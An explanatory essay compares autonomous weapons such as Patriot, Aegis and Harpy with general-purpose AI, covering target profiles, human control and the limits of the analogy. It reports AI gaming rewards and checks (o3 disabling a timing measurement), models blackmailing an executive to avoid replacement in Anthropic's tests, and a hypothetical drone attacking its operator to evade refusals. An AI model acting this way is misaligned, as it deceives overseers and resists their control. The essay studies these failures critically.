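# Autonomous weapons as an analogy for general-purpose AI: what carries over and where it breaks down

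## Autonomous weapons, general-purpose AI and how the two are compared

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons since the 1980s, mostly as defences against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. General-purpose AI, which is newer, is a learned model that can attempt many kinds of task, including some its makers did not plan for. The chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s are familiar examples.

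Autonomous weapons and general-purpose AI share little technology. Writers on AI risk compare them because both make decisions that people used to make, and because some of the weapons have killed the wrong people or failed at the critical moment. Whether these failures are relevant to advanced AI depends on what caused them and whether the same causes apply to a system developed very differently.

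### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments now define autonomous weapons in similar ways, although they disagree on what to do about them. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator is watching and could override. A United Nations expert group provisionally settled on similar wording in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The draft adds that a weapon still counts when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Without that addition, the definition would cover almost no weapons,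 because someone always decides beforehand what kind of target a weapon will attack.

That advance decision is a target profile, the written criteria, such as a radar signal or a flight path, that a target must match before the weapon attacks. A conventional autonomous weapon follows targeting rules written by engineers. It need not contain any AI, as Anews points out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

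The difference between homing on a target and choosing one can be small. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who earlier led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar, which means a person has picked the target. The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a warhead, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. It searches a wide area for any radar that fits its profile and dives into the one it finds. Its operators know roughly where radars may be but not which one it will hit. The Harpy therefore meets the definition of an autonomous weapon and the HARM does not, though both could carry the same seeker.

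Three defensive systems come up as often as Harpy. Patriot is a ground-based battery that tracks aircraft and ballistic missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. Aegis links a warship's radars to its missiles and, in its automatic mode, detects incoming threats and fires on them by itself. Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that shoots at missiles that get past a ship's other defences. Such systems have existed for many years, but Scharre said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that militaries have not widely used them in their automated modes in actual conflicts.

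Scharre distinguishes three degrees of human control over a machine while it is running. With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless somebody halts it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The same equipment can move between these degrees. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until the crew authorises the engagement. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it, so Patriot is an autonomous weapon only in that mode. A Harpy's operators are out of the loop once it is in flight, since they may have no means of recalling it.

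Whether a person is in or out of the loop doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. A thermostat in an empty house runs with its owner out of the loop, while a language model that drafts one email and waits has its user in the loop. The terminology is also not entirely consistent. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", but the same paper classes Harpy as a fully autonomous munition. Claims that such weapons have a forty-year record, or none, usually depend on the definition chosen.

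### How developers make a general-purpose model

Developers train a language model to predict text, without writing a target profile for it. They start with a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) to turn an input into an output, and an enormous collection of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. This quantity is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can continue nearly any text. Because people write about medicine, tax law, software and gossip,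 it learns something about all of them.

At that stage the model continues documents, but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Training on rewards changes this. The model produces answers to a prompt, something scores them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people who choose the better of two replies, a second model that has learned to imitate such choices, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Developers control the text, the prompts and the scoring, but they do not write the procedure the finished model uses to answer a question, and they cannot simply read it off the weights. The model is a learned system in the sense that its behaviour comes from training on data or rewards instead of rules written by hand.

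An agent is such a model with tools and permission to take many steps towards a goal. An ordinary program gives the model a description of the goal and the tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model writes out an action, and the program executes it, adds the result to the text the model is working from, and prompts the model for the next action. This can repeat for hundreds of steps, until the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit. The three degrees of control apply to agents too. If the program waits for a person to approve each command, that person is in the loop. If it displays the commands as they run and offers a stop button, the person is on the loop. If it runs overnight with nobody watching, the person is out of the loop. As with Patriot, the degree of control is a setting and not a property of the model.

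### Control as prediction and correction

Scharre's 2016 paper discusses autonomous systems in general, from toasters to autopilots, before it turns to weapons, so its account of control applies to both weapons and general-purpose AI. Because operators often cannot supervise such a system in real time, he argues, effective control depends on their ability to predict what it will do in the environment where they use it and to correct it when it departs from their intentions. They must also be able to predict the conditions under which it will fail, so that they use it only where it will work. Scharre counts any loss of effective control as a failure, whether the cause is a software bug, a hacker or a change in the weather.

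With a weapon, the result may be an unintended engagement, the US military's term for force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. This report uses "misfire" more broadly, for any documented case in which an automated weapon attacked something its users did not intend it to attack or failed to do its job.

Being able to predict what a system will do can partly make up for being unable to correct it, and vice versa. Nobody can correct a Harpy once it is on its way, so the crew must launch it only where a radar is almost certain to be hostile. A slow machine with an attentive operator doesn't need to be as predictable. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel and brake. These add real protection at low speed with an alert driver, but at highway speed in dense traffic with a distracted driver, they are "merely the illusion of control".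 He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects or stops it.

Predicting what a system will do requires knowing its operating envelope, the conditions (place, time, target type, inputs) for which engineers designed and tested it. Outside the envelope, the usual problem is brittleness, the tendency to fail badly in situations that the system's rules or training did not cover. Scharre attributes this to a lack of common sense. An autonomous system does exactly what its programmers told it to do and, unlike a person, cannot depart from its instructions when they no longer suit the situation.

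Scharre adds a footnote to that sentence. He writes that a future artificial general intelligence could, in theory, take in the broader context and adapt to novel situations, but that such systems "would introduce other potentially more serious challenges", for which he refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The footnote matters for anyone who wants to borrow the paper's conclusions, because much of the paper's argument depends on brittleness, and Scharre did not offer that argument as an account of general AI. Today's models fall between brittle weapons systems and the general intelligence he describes. They cope with unfamiliar requests in a way no Patriot battery could, but they still sometimes fail outside their training. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre allowed that such a model might judge an ambiguous missile alarm as well as a good officer would, but he questioned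 how reliably it would do so.

The two abilities still apply despite the footnote, since they assume nothing about how a system works inside. But they do assume that the system doesn't interfere with people's control of it. A Patriot battery does nothing to make itself harder to predict or switch off, but we can't assume the same of a model that has learned from rewards.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what

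John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on and around Patriot since the late 1970s, makes the most direct claim. He complains that enthusiasts for newer kinds of automation tend to regard experience with older systems as out of date. He grants that the technology has improved, but the lessons he has in mind mostly concern the people who still have some role, such as watching a machine that is nearly always right and taking over when it is wrong. Better technology does not make that role easier to perform.

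Hawley wrote much of this in a 1992 working paper. He recalls that after Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is his own account of his foresight, but he makes only a modest claim for his field, which he says is very good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur and very weak at predicting their timing and number. The newer automation he considered in 2017 was self-driving cars and future weapons, so applying his lessons to someone supervising a language-model agent requires an argument that the two jobs are alike.

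Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, looks at the organisation around the machine instead. The background is a dispute among students of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow held in 1984 that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system. Other researchers, partly in reaction, studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid to learn how organisations that run dangerous technology manage to avoid them. They described a set of habits common to what they called high-reliability organisations:

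- They study near misses, and treat a quiet spell as a sign that nobody is looking hard enough.
- They keep people of varied training on hand, so that more than one reading of an odd event gets a hearing.
- A small group always has a close awareness of the whole operation.
- Teams practise improvising.
- Anyone may raise an alarm and halt the work.

Dietterich uses Aegis as his weapons case. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. Relying on a later book by Scharre, Dietterich reports that the US Navy then adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers. He concludes that developers should build AI to fit into such an organisation. The AI should look out for anomalies and near misses, draw on diverse models so that no single error is decisive, and route each problem to the right person. He also concludes that nobody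 should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot reach high reliability, and he illustrates this with face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of the alarms were wrong. Staff with enough time could check each alarm, but an officer with a body camera, facing a person she believes to be armed, could not. Finally, Dietterich proposes that AI should monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence and have the power to halt operations.

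There is little evidence from weapons that better organisational practices reduce accidents. Dietterich's short note reports that the Navy changed its practices, but not that accidents became rarer as a result. Hawley offers some contrast, judging that the Army's Patriot units never qualified as high-reliability organisations, but the weapons and services also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of organisation. The advice against deployment in unfit organisations transfers most readily to general-purpose AI, but it would be very restrictive there. A cruiser has one trained crew under one command, whereas the users of a general-purpose model include hospitals, teenagers and small firms, and many belong to no relevant organisation. The idea of an AI that supervises its supervisors is harder to accept, because people would first need reason to trust the AI's judgement.

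Some campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons also see it as practice for governing general AI. In both fields, they argue, rivals who fear coming second will neglect safety, secrecy makes agreement harder, and loss of control is a central worry. The danger in both comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. Cooperation between military powers needs institutions and habits that take time to develop, but most bodies that discuss AI policy leave out military questions to make agreement easier, and so get no practice at the hardest part. In the campaigners' view, weapons that hunt people should be the easiest place to begin, because they are as unpopular with AI researchers as with the public.

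Critics who share the worry about general AI raise several objections to treating a treaty on autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for governing it. General AI may well emerge from commercial services or scientific research, where a treaty about warfare would have little effect, and defenders of the rehearsal concede that the precedent would then count for less. A rule that a human must approve every attack might accomplish nothing if the human routinely gives approval without understanding the basis for the machine's decision. Some critics fear that a clumsy treaty would use up the goodwill that later and more important rules will need. Defenders expect each agreement to make the next one easier, and cite the convention on biological weapons, but neither side has much evidence for its view of goodwill. Critics also object that a ban is the wrong thing to practise if people want general AI to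 be developed safely. Defenders reply that a treaty would leave plenty of defensive and non-lethal systems to practise on. Some critics doubt that weapons are the easy case at all, given the influence of defence companies and national security concerns.

There is now some evidence on that last doubt. In September 2026 the states in the UN talks agreed a non-binding text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on late changes, and the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In November the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack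 of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said that the path to binding rules was still open. Even so, the supposedly easy case has taken more than ten years to get this far, and the negotiators could not agree to keep a mention of predictability, which is half of what Scharre means by control. Part of the delay comes from the convention's consensus rule, which lets a few states hold back the 163 that called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before the review conference. Talks on general AI under another voting rule might go differently, and perhaps better.

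### When an analogy supports a conclusion

That remark about voting rules is an instance of a general test. An analogy supports a conclusion only if the feature that produced the outcome in the first case is also present in the second. For example, a missile battery and a software agent are both fast, but that similarity matters only if speed caused the battery to fail. If the second system lacks the relevant feature, the analogy doesn't support the conclusion, though the system may still fail in some other way.

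Patriot's history contains a good example. Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the control logic for the automatic mode had come from. The engineer replied that his firm had adapted it from Safeguard, an American defence against ballistic missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once Safeguard was authorised to fire, its computer ran the battle more or less alone. Hawley thinks that was reasonable, since Safeguard's job was to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when tolerance for risk would be very high. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air that friendly aircraft also use, where the chance of mistaking one object for another is much greater. It would still have been natural to infer that the same automation would suit both systems, because both had radars and interceptors, very little time, and matching algorithms. Hawley counts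 this uncritical transfer among the causes of the 2003 shootdowns.

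## Written targets and learned aims

Engineers and crews write down the objective of a conventional autonomous weapon, and anyone with access to the documents can read it. Developers of a learned system write down something else, usually a reward or a set of examples. Training turns this into behaviour, and the developers then have to work out what the behaviour is aimed at.

### From sensor reading to launch

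Every weapon that picks its own targets follows the same three steps, according to *Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the analysis meets certain conditions. The target profile is used in the second step. In a simple anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the profile is any weight above about 10 kg.

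Harpy has a radar receiver in place of the pressure plate. It compares features of each signal, such as its frequency and pulse timing, with the profile it carries. If nothing matches, it keeps searching. If something does, its rule is to home in on the source and dive into it. None of these steps establishes who owns the radar or what is next to it. Scharre points out that a HARM crew can weigh such things for the one radar they have chosen, whereas a Harpy crew can only judge whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general.

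Designers can change the engagement rule without changing the profile. Mini Harpy, a later weapon from the same manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, also waits for a radar signal and locks on to it. But it adds a camera and, according to the company's announcement in Janes, lets operators call off the attack at any stage.

Aegis has more to sort out, because the air around a warship contains many objects that it should not attack. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, the radar detects an object, software merges data from several sensors into a single track (a running record of the object's position and movement), and operators then select a weapon. The US Navy's fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* lists the radar's capacity as more than 100 targets at once, which is too many for a crew to assess one by one in a mass attack.

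The crew therefore writes engagement rules in advance. The Navy calls these rules doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, refers to crews entering doctrine by hand to select how the combat system reacts automatically to threats. The conditions can include an object's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its reply to an electronic identification signal. For example, an invented rule might be to fire if an object is within 20 nautical miles, below 1,000 feet, faster than 500 knots and heading for the ship, and has not answered the identification signal. In automatic mode, the software checks each object it tracks against these five conditions and launches when all five hold.

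### A correct rule and the wrong object

Suppose an allied jet with a broken transponder flies low and fast towards that ship. All five conditions hold, so the system fires. The radar, software and missile all work correctly. The mistake is that the crew meant "hostile missile or aircraft" but wrote five conditions that can also hold for an allied jet.

Moyes describes this difference with two overlapping sets: *P*, the things that match the profile, and *I*, the things the users mean to attack. The weapon will mistakenly attack objects that are in *P* but not in *I*, and it will miss objects that are in *I* but not in *P*. A mine set off by a weight of 10 kg has a very large *P*, which includes children, livestock and cars as well as enemy soldiers. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kg has a smaller *P*, but it still includes a school bus. Narrowing the profile reduces mistaken attacks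 and usually increases the number of targets missed. Moyes calls the target profile "only an approximation of intent", and adds that the difference is more likely to matter the more objects a weapon encounters.

How much it matters depends on where people use the weapon. Moyes considers a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines, used by a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles. If the area holds four armoured vehicles and nothing else with an engine, the profile is good enough. If 16 civilian cars are also there, and the same weapon attacks whichever engine it finds first, the chance of hitting an armoured vehicle could fall to 4 in 20. The commander can foresee this only if someone has tested the profile on ordinary cars. Moyes warns against testing it on armour alone and then telling commanders that the weapon attacks only armour.

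Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. One was a British Tornado, which the battery classified as an anti-radar missile because its flight path met the criteria for one. Because somebody had written those criteria, investigators could find them and see that they were too broad.

That advantage disappears if engineers train the profile instead of writing it. A recogniser trained on pictures or signals may respond to features that no person would notice, and its false alarms may look nothing like the target to a person. Moyes (2019) proposed prohibiting weapons whose machine-learned profiles leave commanders unaware of the conditions that actually trigger an attack. But even a weapon with a learned profile has learned only what to recognise, and its engagement rule still comes from engineers. Learning has a larger role when it also shapes what the system does with what it recognises.

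### Where a learned system's aims come from

"Aim" here means an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards in a range of circumstances. The term does not imply that the system has feelings or awareness. Rewards score a system's behaviour but do not specify how the system should produce it, so if two internal procedures score equally well throughout training, the scores do not favour the one the developer intended.

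Developers cannot read a trained model's aims directly from its weights, so they rely on indirect evidence. They can ask a language model what it is pursuing, but the same training also shaped its answer. They can search its internal activity for patterns, which sometimes works for a single trait. Mostly they infer its aims from its behaviour, but behaviour on the training tasks cannot show which of two aims a model has if both earn the same score on those tasks.

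A weapon's rule can differ from its users' intentions only if people write something other than what they mean. With a reward-trained system, the reward can likewise differ from what people intend, and the aim that training produces can also differ from the reward.

The first gap is where an agent can exploit a flawed reward. OpenAI researchers described a well-known case in 2016. They trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and used the game's score as the reward. Players earned points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats. On average, it scored about 20% more than human players without completing the race.

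Language-model agents do this too. METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated when asked to write a faster program. In one attempt, its code found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled the measurement of its running time. When METR later asked the model whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, the model answered no, so a misunderstanding of the task would be a poor explanation for the cheating.

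A weapon with a badly written target profile doesn't search for easier ways to satisfy it. Patriot applied its criteria to the Tornado as it would have to any other object.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can learn the wrong aim even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using small neural networks that played arcade games. Their best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which was exactly what the researchers intended. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. But in every training level, the coin was at the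 far right, against a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training, and the agent had learned to go right. It picked up the coin slightly more often than a policy that couldn't see it would have by chance. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, suggested that a small margin of this kind arises simply because a trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

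Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They also give a formal test. For a path τ that the agent takes through a level, they define

*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | R) η(R).

Here R ranges over possible reward functions, η(R) is how plausible each one was beforehand, and *p*(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path. *p*_dev(τ) is the same sum over policies that pursue nothing in particular. If the agent earns little of the intended reward but *p*_agt exceeds *p*_dev on average, the agent appears to be pursuing a goal, but the wrong one. The researchers could calculate these sums only in a very simple grid world. For the arcade games, they proposed a likely wrong goal and tested it against alternatives, such as a tendency to head for the wall rather than move right.

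Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large region. There seems to be no general figure for how much variety is enough. A developer also has to know which feature to vary, and the CoinRun researchers knew because they had created the misleading pattern themselves.

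In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data did not settle whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference came from the network and the training method. A fourth game rewarded the agent for opening chests, which required keys. The agent trained in levels where keys were scarce and came to treat collecting them as a goal in itself. In levels where keys were plentiful, it collected every key it could find before opening the remaining chests.

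A Harpy that dives into the wrong radar behaves much like the CoinRun agent. Both competently follow a stand-in (a radar signal, the right-hand side of the level) that usually coincides with what people want. But the Harpy's makers chose its stand-in and can check before launch which other radars would match it. The CoinRun agent learned to go right without anyone choosing that goal or writing it into the reward, and the researchers could see it only after they moved the coin.

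### Narrow training with broad effects

CoinRun is old by the standards of the field, and its agents could only play a game. Research on language models has since produced a less expected result. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took models already trained to be helpful and fine-tuned them, which means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. They used about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave essentially none.

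The most informative comparison used insecure code again, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security class. The effect disappeared, so the code itself was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant gives bad code to people who trust it without warning them, and this seems to have spread to its other behavior. Researchers call the result emergent misalignment.

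Later studies found the same effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The researchers then tried to repair the damage by steering. They found a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty, and pushed the fine-tuned model's activity along it. This raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, compared with 56.3% for the original model. But with the better of the two steering methods, 20.8% of answers were still misaligned. A developer who measured only honesty would have concluded that the steered model was better than the original.

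The effect is also uneven, with a fine-tuned model answering some questions badly and others normally. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could partly predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found none that convincingly taught the narrow task equally well without the broad harm. The first result is mildly encouraging, since developers may be able to guard against what they can predict, but it is a statistical forecast about particular questions and falls far short of listing the model's aims.

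These experiments used deliberately bad data, and most of the published work uses open or older models because outside researchers can fine-tune them. We can therefore infer little from the rates about how often the newest commercial models behave this way in normal use, but the results do reflect how such models are built. Adding one radar to Harpy's profile doesn't change which other radars it attacks, barring bugs, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for every task, so training it on code or finance can change its answers to questions about politics.

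### The drone that "killed its operator"

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated test of an AI drone tasked with finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. According to the Society's write-up, which Willison (2023) preserved on his blog, training had "reinforced" destroying the missiles as the preferred option, and the drone then treated the human's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. In the rest of the story, as PolitiFact recounts it, the drone was trained not to kill the operator and then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send the refusals.

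The story spread widely, and on 2 June the Society added a correction. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* records that Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* reports that the Air Force said his remarks had been taken out of context. But in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Hamilton said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

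Whether the scenario is plausible depends on how engineers build the drone. Suppose they train it with one point for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on three of the ten sites. A drone that obeys scores 7, while one that kills the operator first can destroy all ten sites and score 10. If the engineers then subtract 100 points for killing the operator, that strategy scores −90, but destroying the tower instead still scores 10. As is typical of reward exploitation, each penalty blocks one route and leaves another open. To learn either strategy in training, the drone would need a simulator that let it attack the operator and the tower and kept awarding points after they were gone. A more general model, which would be a different kind of machine, might work out the plan without having tried it.

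A conventional autonomous weapon cannot do what the drone did in the story. Harpy has no representation of its crew and earns no points, so a refusal cannot count as an obstacle to a higher score. It could kill its operators if they stood next to a radar that matched the profile, but that would be the familiar error of applying a correct rule to the wrong object. The story attributed a failure of reward-trained systems to a military drone, so it sounded like news about weapons that armed forces already had.

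More careful writers do something similar. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that such weapons may exploit rewards, misgeneralise goals and resist shutdown, and they illustrate each danger with an invented scenario. In one, a system has the task of reducing enemy presence by minimising the sound of gunfire, and it attacks building sites and celebratory fireworks. This would be reward exploitation if training had taught the system to lower a noise reading. But if engineers had written "attack anything that sounds like gunfire", these would be false matches that a narrower target profile would prevent. In another, a drone "programmed" to track enemy movements follows aid convoys. Colijn and Podar present this as goal misgeneralisation, but a drone with a poor recogniser would do the same. Their warnings make sense for future weapons that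 engineers train with rewards, but they are not findings about the weapons in the record so far.

### Evidence about aims

That record is therefore very weak evidence about misaligned aims. Let *M* be the hypothesis that reward-trained systems often acquire aims their developers did not intend. Evidence *E* changes the odds of *M* by the ratio P(*E* | *M*) / P(*E* | not *M*). Let *E* be the fact that no Phalanx or Harpy has ever attacked its crew to reach more targets. Engineers wrote the rules of these weapons, so we would expect *E* whether *M* is true or false. The ratio is about 1, so the odds barely change. The same goes for the Patriot shootdowns, which broad criteria would have made possible in either case. So it is a mistake to feel reassured about advanced AI because no weapon has turned on its crew in forty years, or to feel more worried about misaligned aims because of the shootdowns.

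Autonomous weapons illustrate the first gap, between what designers intend and the criterion they write. Engineers who had a narrow task and knew that an error would kill people still wrote criteria that matched a friendly aircraft. People who write rewards for general-purpose models have a much wider task, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better. Conventional weapons do not have the second gap, so evidence about it has to come from learned systems.

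In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. Its researchers had models from several developers handle email at an invented company and gave them a harmless business goal. Each model would read in the emails that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. In some versions, it would also find compromising information about the executive in charge. Models from every developer sometimes did harmful things, such as blackmailing the executive or leaking documents. They did so less often when instructed not to, but they did not stop.

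Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had blocked most of the acceptable ways out and placed the means of blackmail where the model was bound to notice it. A system that learned from novels and films might simply continue the story in the obvious way. Anthropic conceded that the scenarios were artificial and said it knew of no such case in real use. It replied that the experiments tested whether training had ruled out such behaviour, and that agents working in very large numbers will sometimes meet strange combinations of circumstances. It also reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was probably a test. This counts somewhat against play-acting, though what a model writes about its beliefs is weak evidence of them. The objection is a good reason not to treat the blackmail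 rates as forecasts, but the experiments still showed that these models could resort to blackmail despite their safety training.

Anthropic has reported that its models since late 2025 hardly ever resort to blackmail in these scenarios. Improved training is probably part of the reason. But the scenarios have been public since 2025, so later models may have been trained on descriptions of them, and newer models are also more likely to recognise a test. This makes the low rates harder to interpret than the earlier high ones.

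## Operating inside and outside the intended conditions

A target profile that works among armoured vehicles can fail among civilian cars, so armed forces restrict where, when and against what their crews may use an autonomous weapon. These restrictions provide much of a conventional autonomous weapon's safety. The Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft after the US Army had relaxed such restrictions.

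### How commanders limit a weapon

Commanders can confine a weapon to an area, such as a stretch of sea away from shipping lanes. They can also keep it active for only a short time, because civilian ships may later enter an area that was empty when the weapon was activated. Running time can also affect how well the weapon works. The Patriot battery that failed to stop a missile at Dhahran in 1991 had been on for longer than its designers expected. Commanders can restrict the weapon to targets that civilians rarely resemble, and Scharre considers a weapon that attacks only tanks or radars less hazardous to civilians than one that attacks people. They can also decide who may activate the weapon and when, for example only after a warning of a missile attack. In 2016, Scharre thought that armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in places without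 civilians, such as under the sea, if the limits on time and area were tight enough.

These limits reduce the expected number of mistaken attacks. Suppose that objects the crew does not want to hit pass through the area at a rate of *r* per hour, that the weapon wrongly matches a fraction *q* of them to its profile, and that it stays on for *t* hours. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then *r* × *q* × *t*. If ten such objects pass each hour, the weapon wrongly matches one in 1,000 of them, and it stays on for 100 hours, the crew should expect one mistaken attack. If they switch it on only for a one-hour alert, the expected number falls to 0.01.

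The weak point in this calculation is *q*, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the weapon. Engineers measure it on objects they thought to test, and it may be far higher for others.

A weapon's fuel and range limit it physically, but most of the other limits are orders that a crew has to know and follow. Those orders can also make the weapon useless. After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot operations in the field, let the batteries fire only with its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war.

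### The automatic mode that Patriot inherited

Patriot's automatic mode operated outside its intended conditions from the start, because its logic came from Safeguard, the defence against nuclear missiles. The move to lower airspace raised *r*, because allied jets and airliners fly there, and *q*, because some of them can look like threats. It also reduced the number of tolerable mistakes.

The Army had good advice about this early on. Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in January 1984. Some in the Army wanted the automatic mode to be the preferred way of using it, but the studies supported the opposite view, at least for defence against aircraft, because the algorithms were too brittle. A rule-based program checks whether an object meets its conditions, and it must classify even an object that half resembles a threat as either a threat or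 not. The crew has to judge the doubtful cases, if it has the time and expertise. The Army therefore told crews in its first guidance not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

Crews stopped following this guidance in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to take part in each engagement, and switched to automatic mode. Analysts later disputed how many Scuds they had hit, but the Army was impressed, and Hawley describes complacency that turned into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. He had also heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, caused by the system misclassifying what it was tracking. The Army then relied more on the automation while reducing its crews' training and experience.

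Ballistic missiles were close to the targets Safeguard's logic was designed for, so its success against Scuds gave the Army little evidence about how the same logic would treat an allied jet. The Army saw the system work under some conditions and became confident that it would work under all of them. This lesson carries over to general-purpose AI almost unchanged. If a firm's model answers 10,000 customer questions well, the firm will be persuaded to let it issue refunds, even though those answers are little evidence of what the model will do with that permission.

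Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the engagement logic as it ran. He adds that rote drills make operators brittle in the same way as the algorithms, able to handle only the situations they have drilled. Adding a human operator to a brittle system therefore helps only if the operator has practised the cases the system gets wrong.

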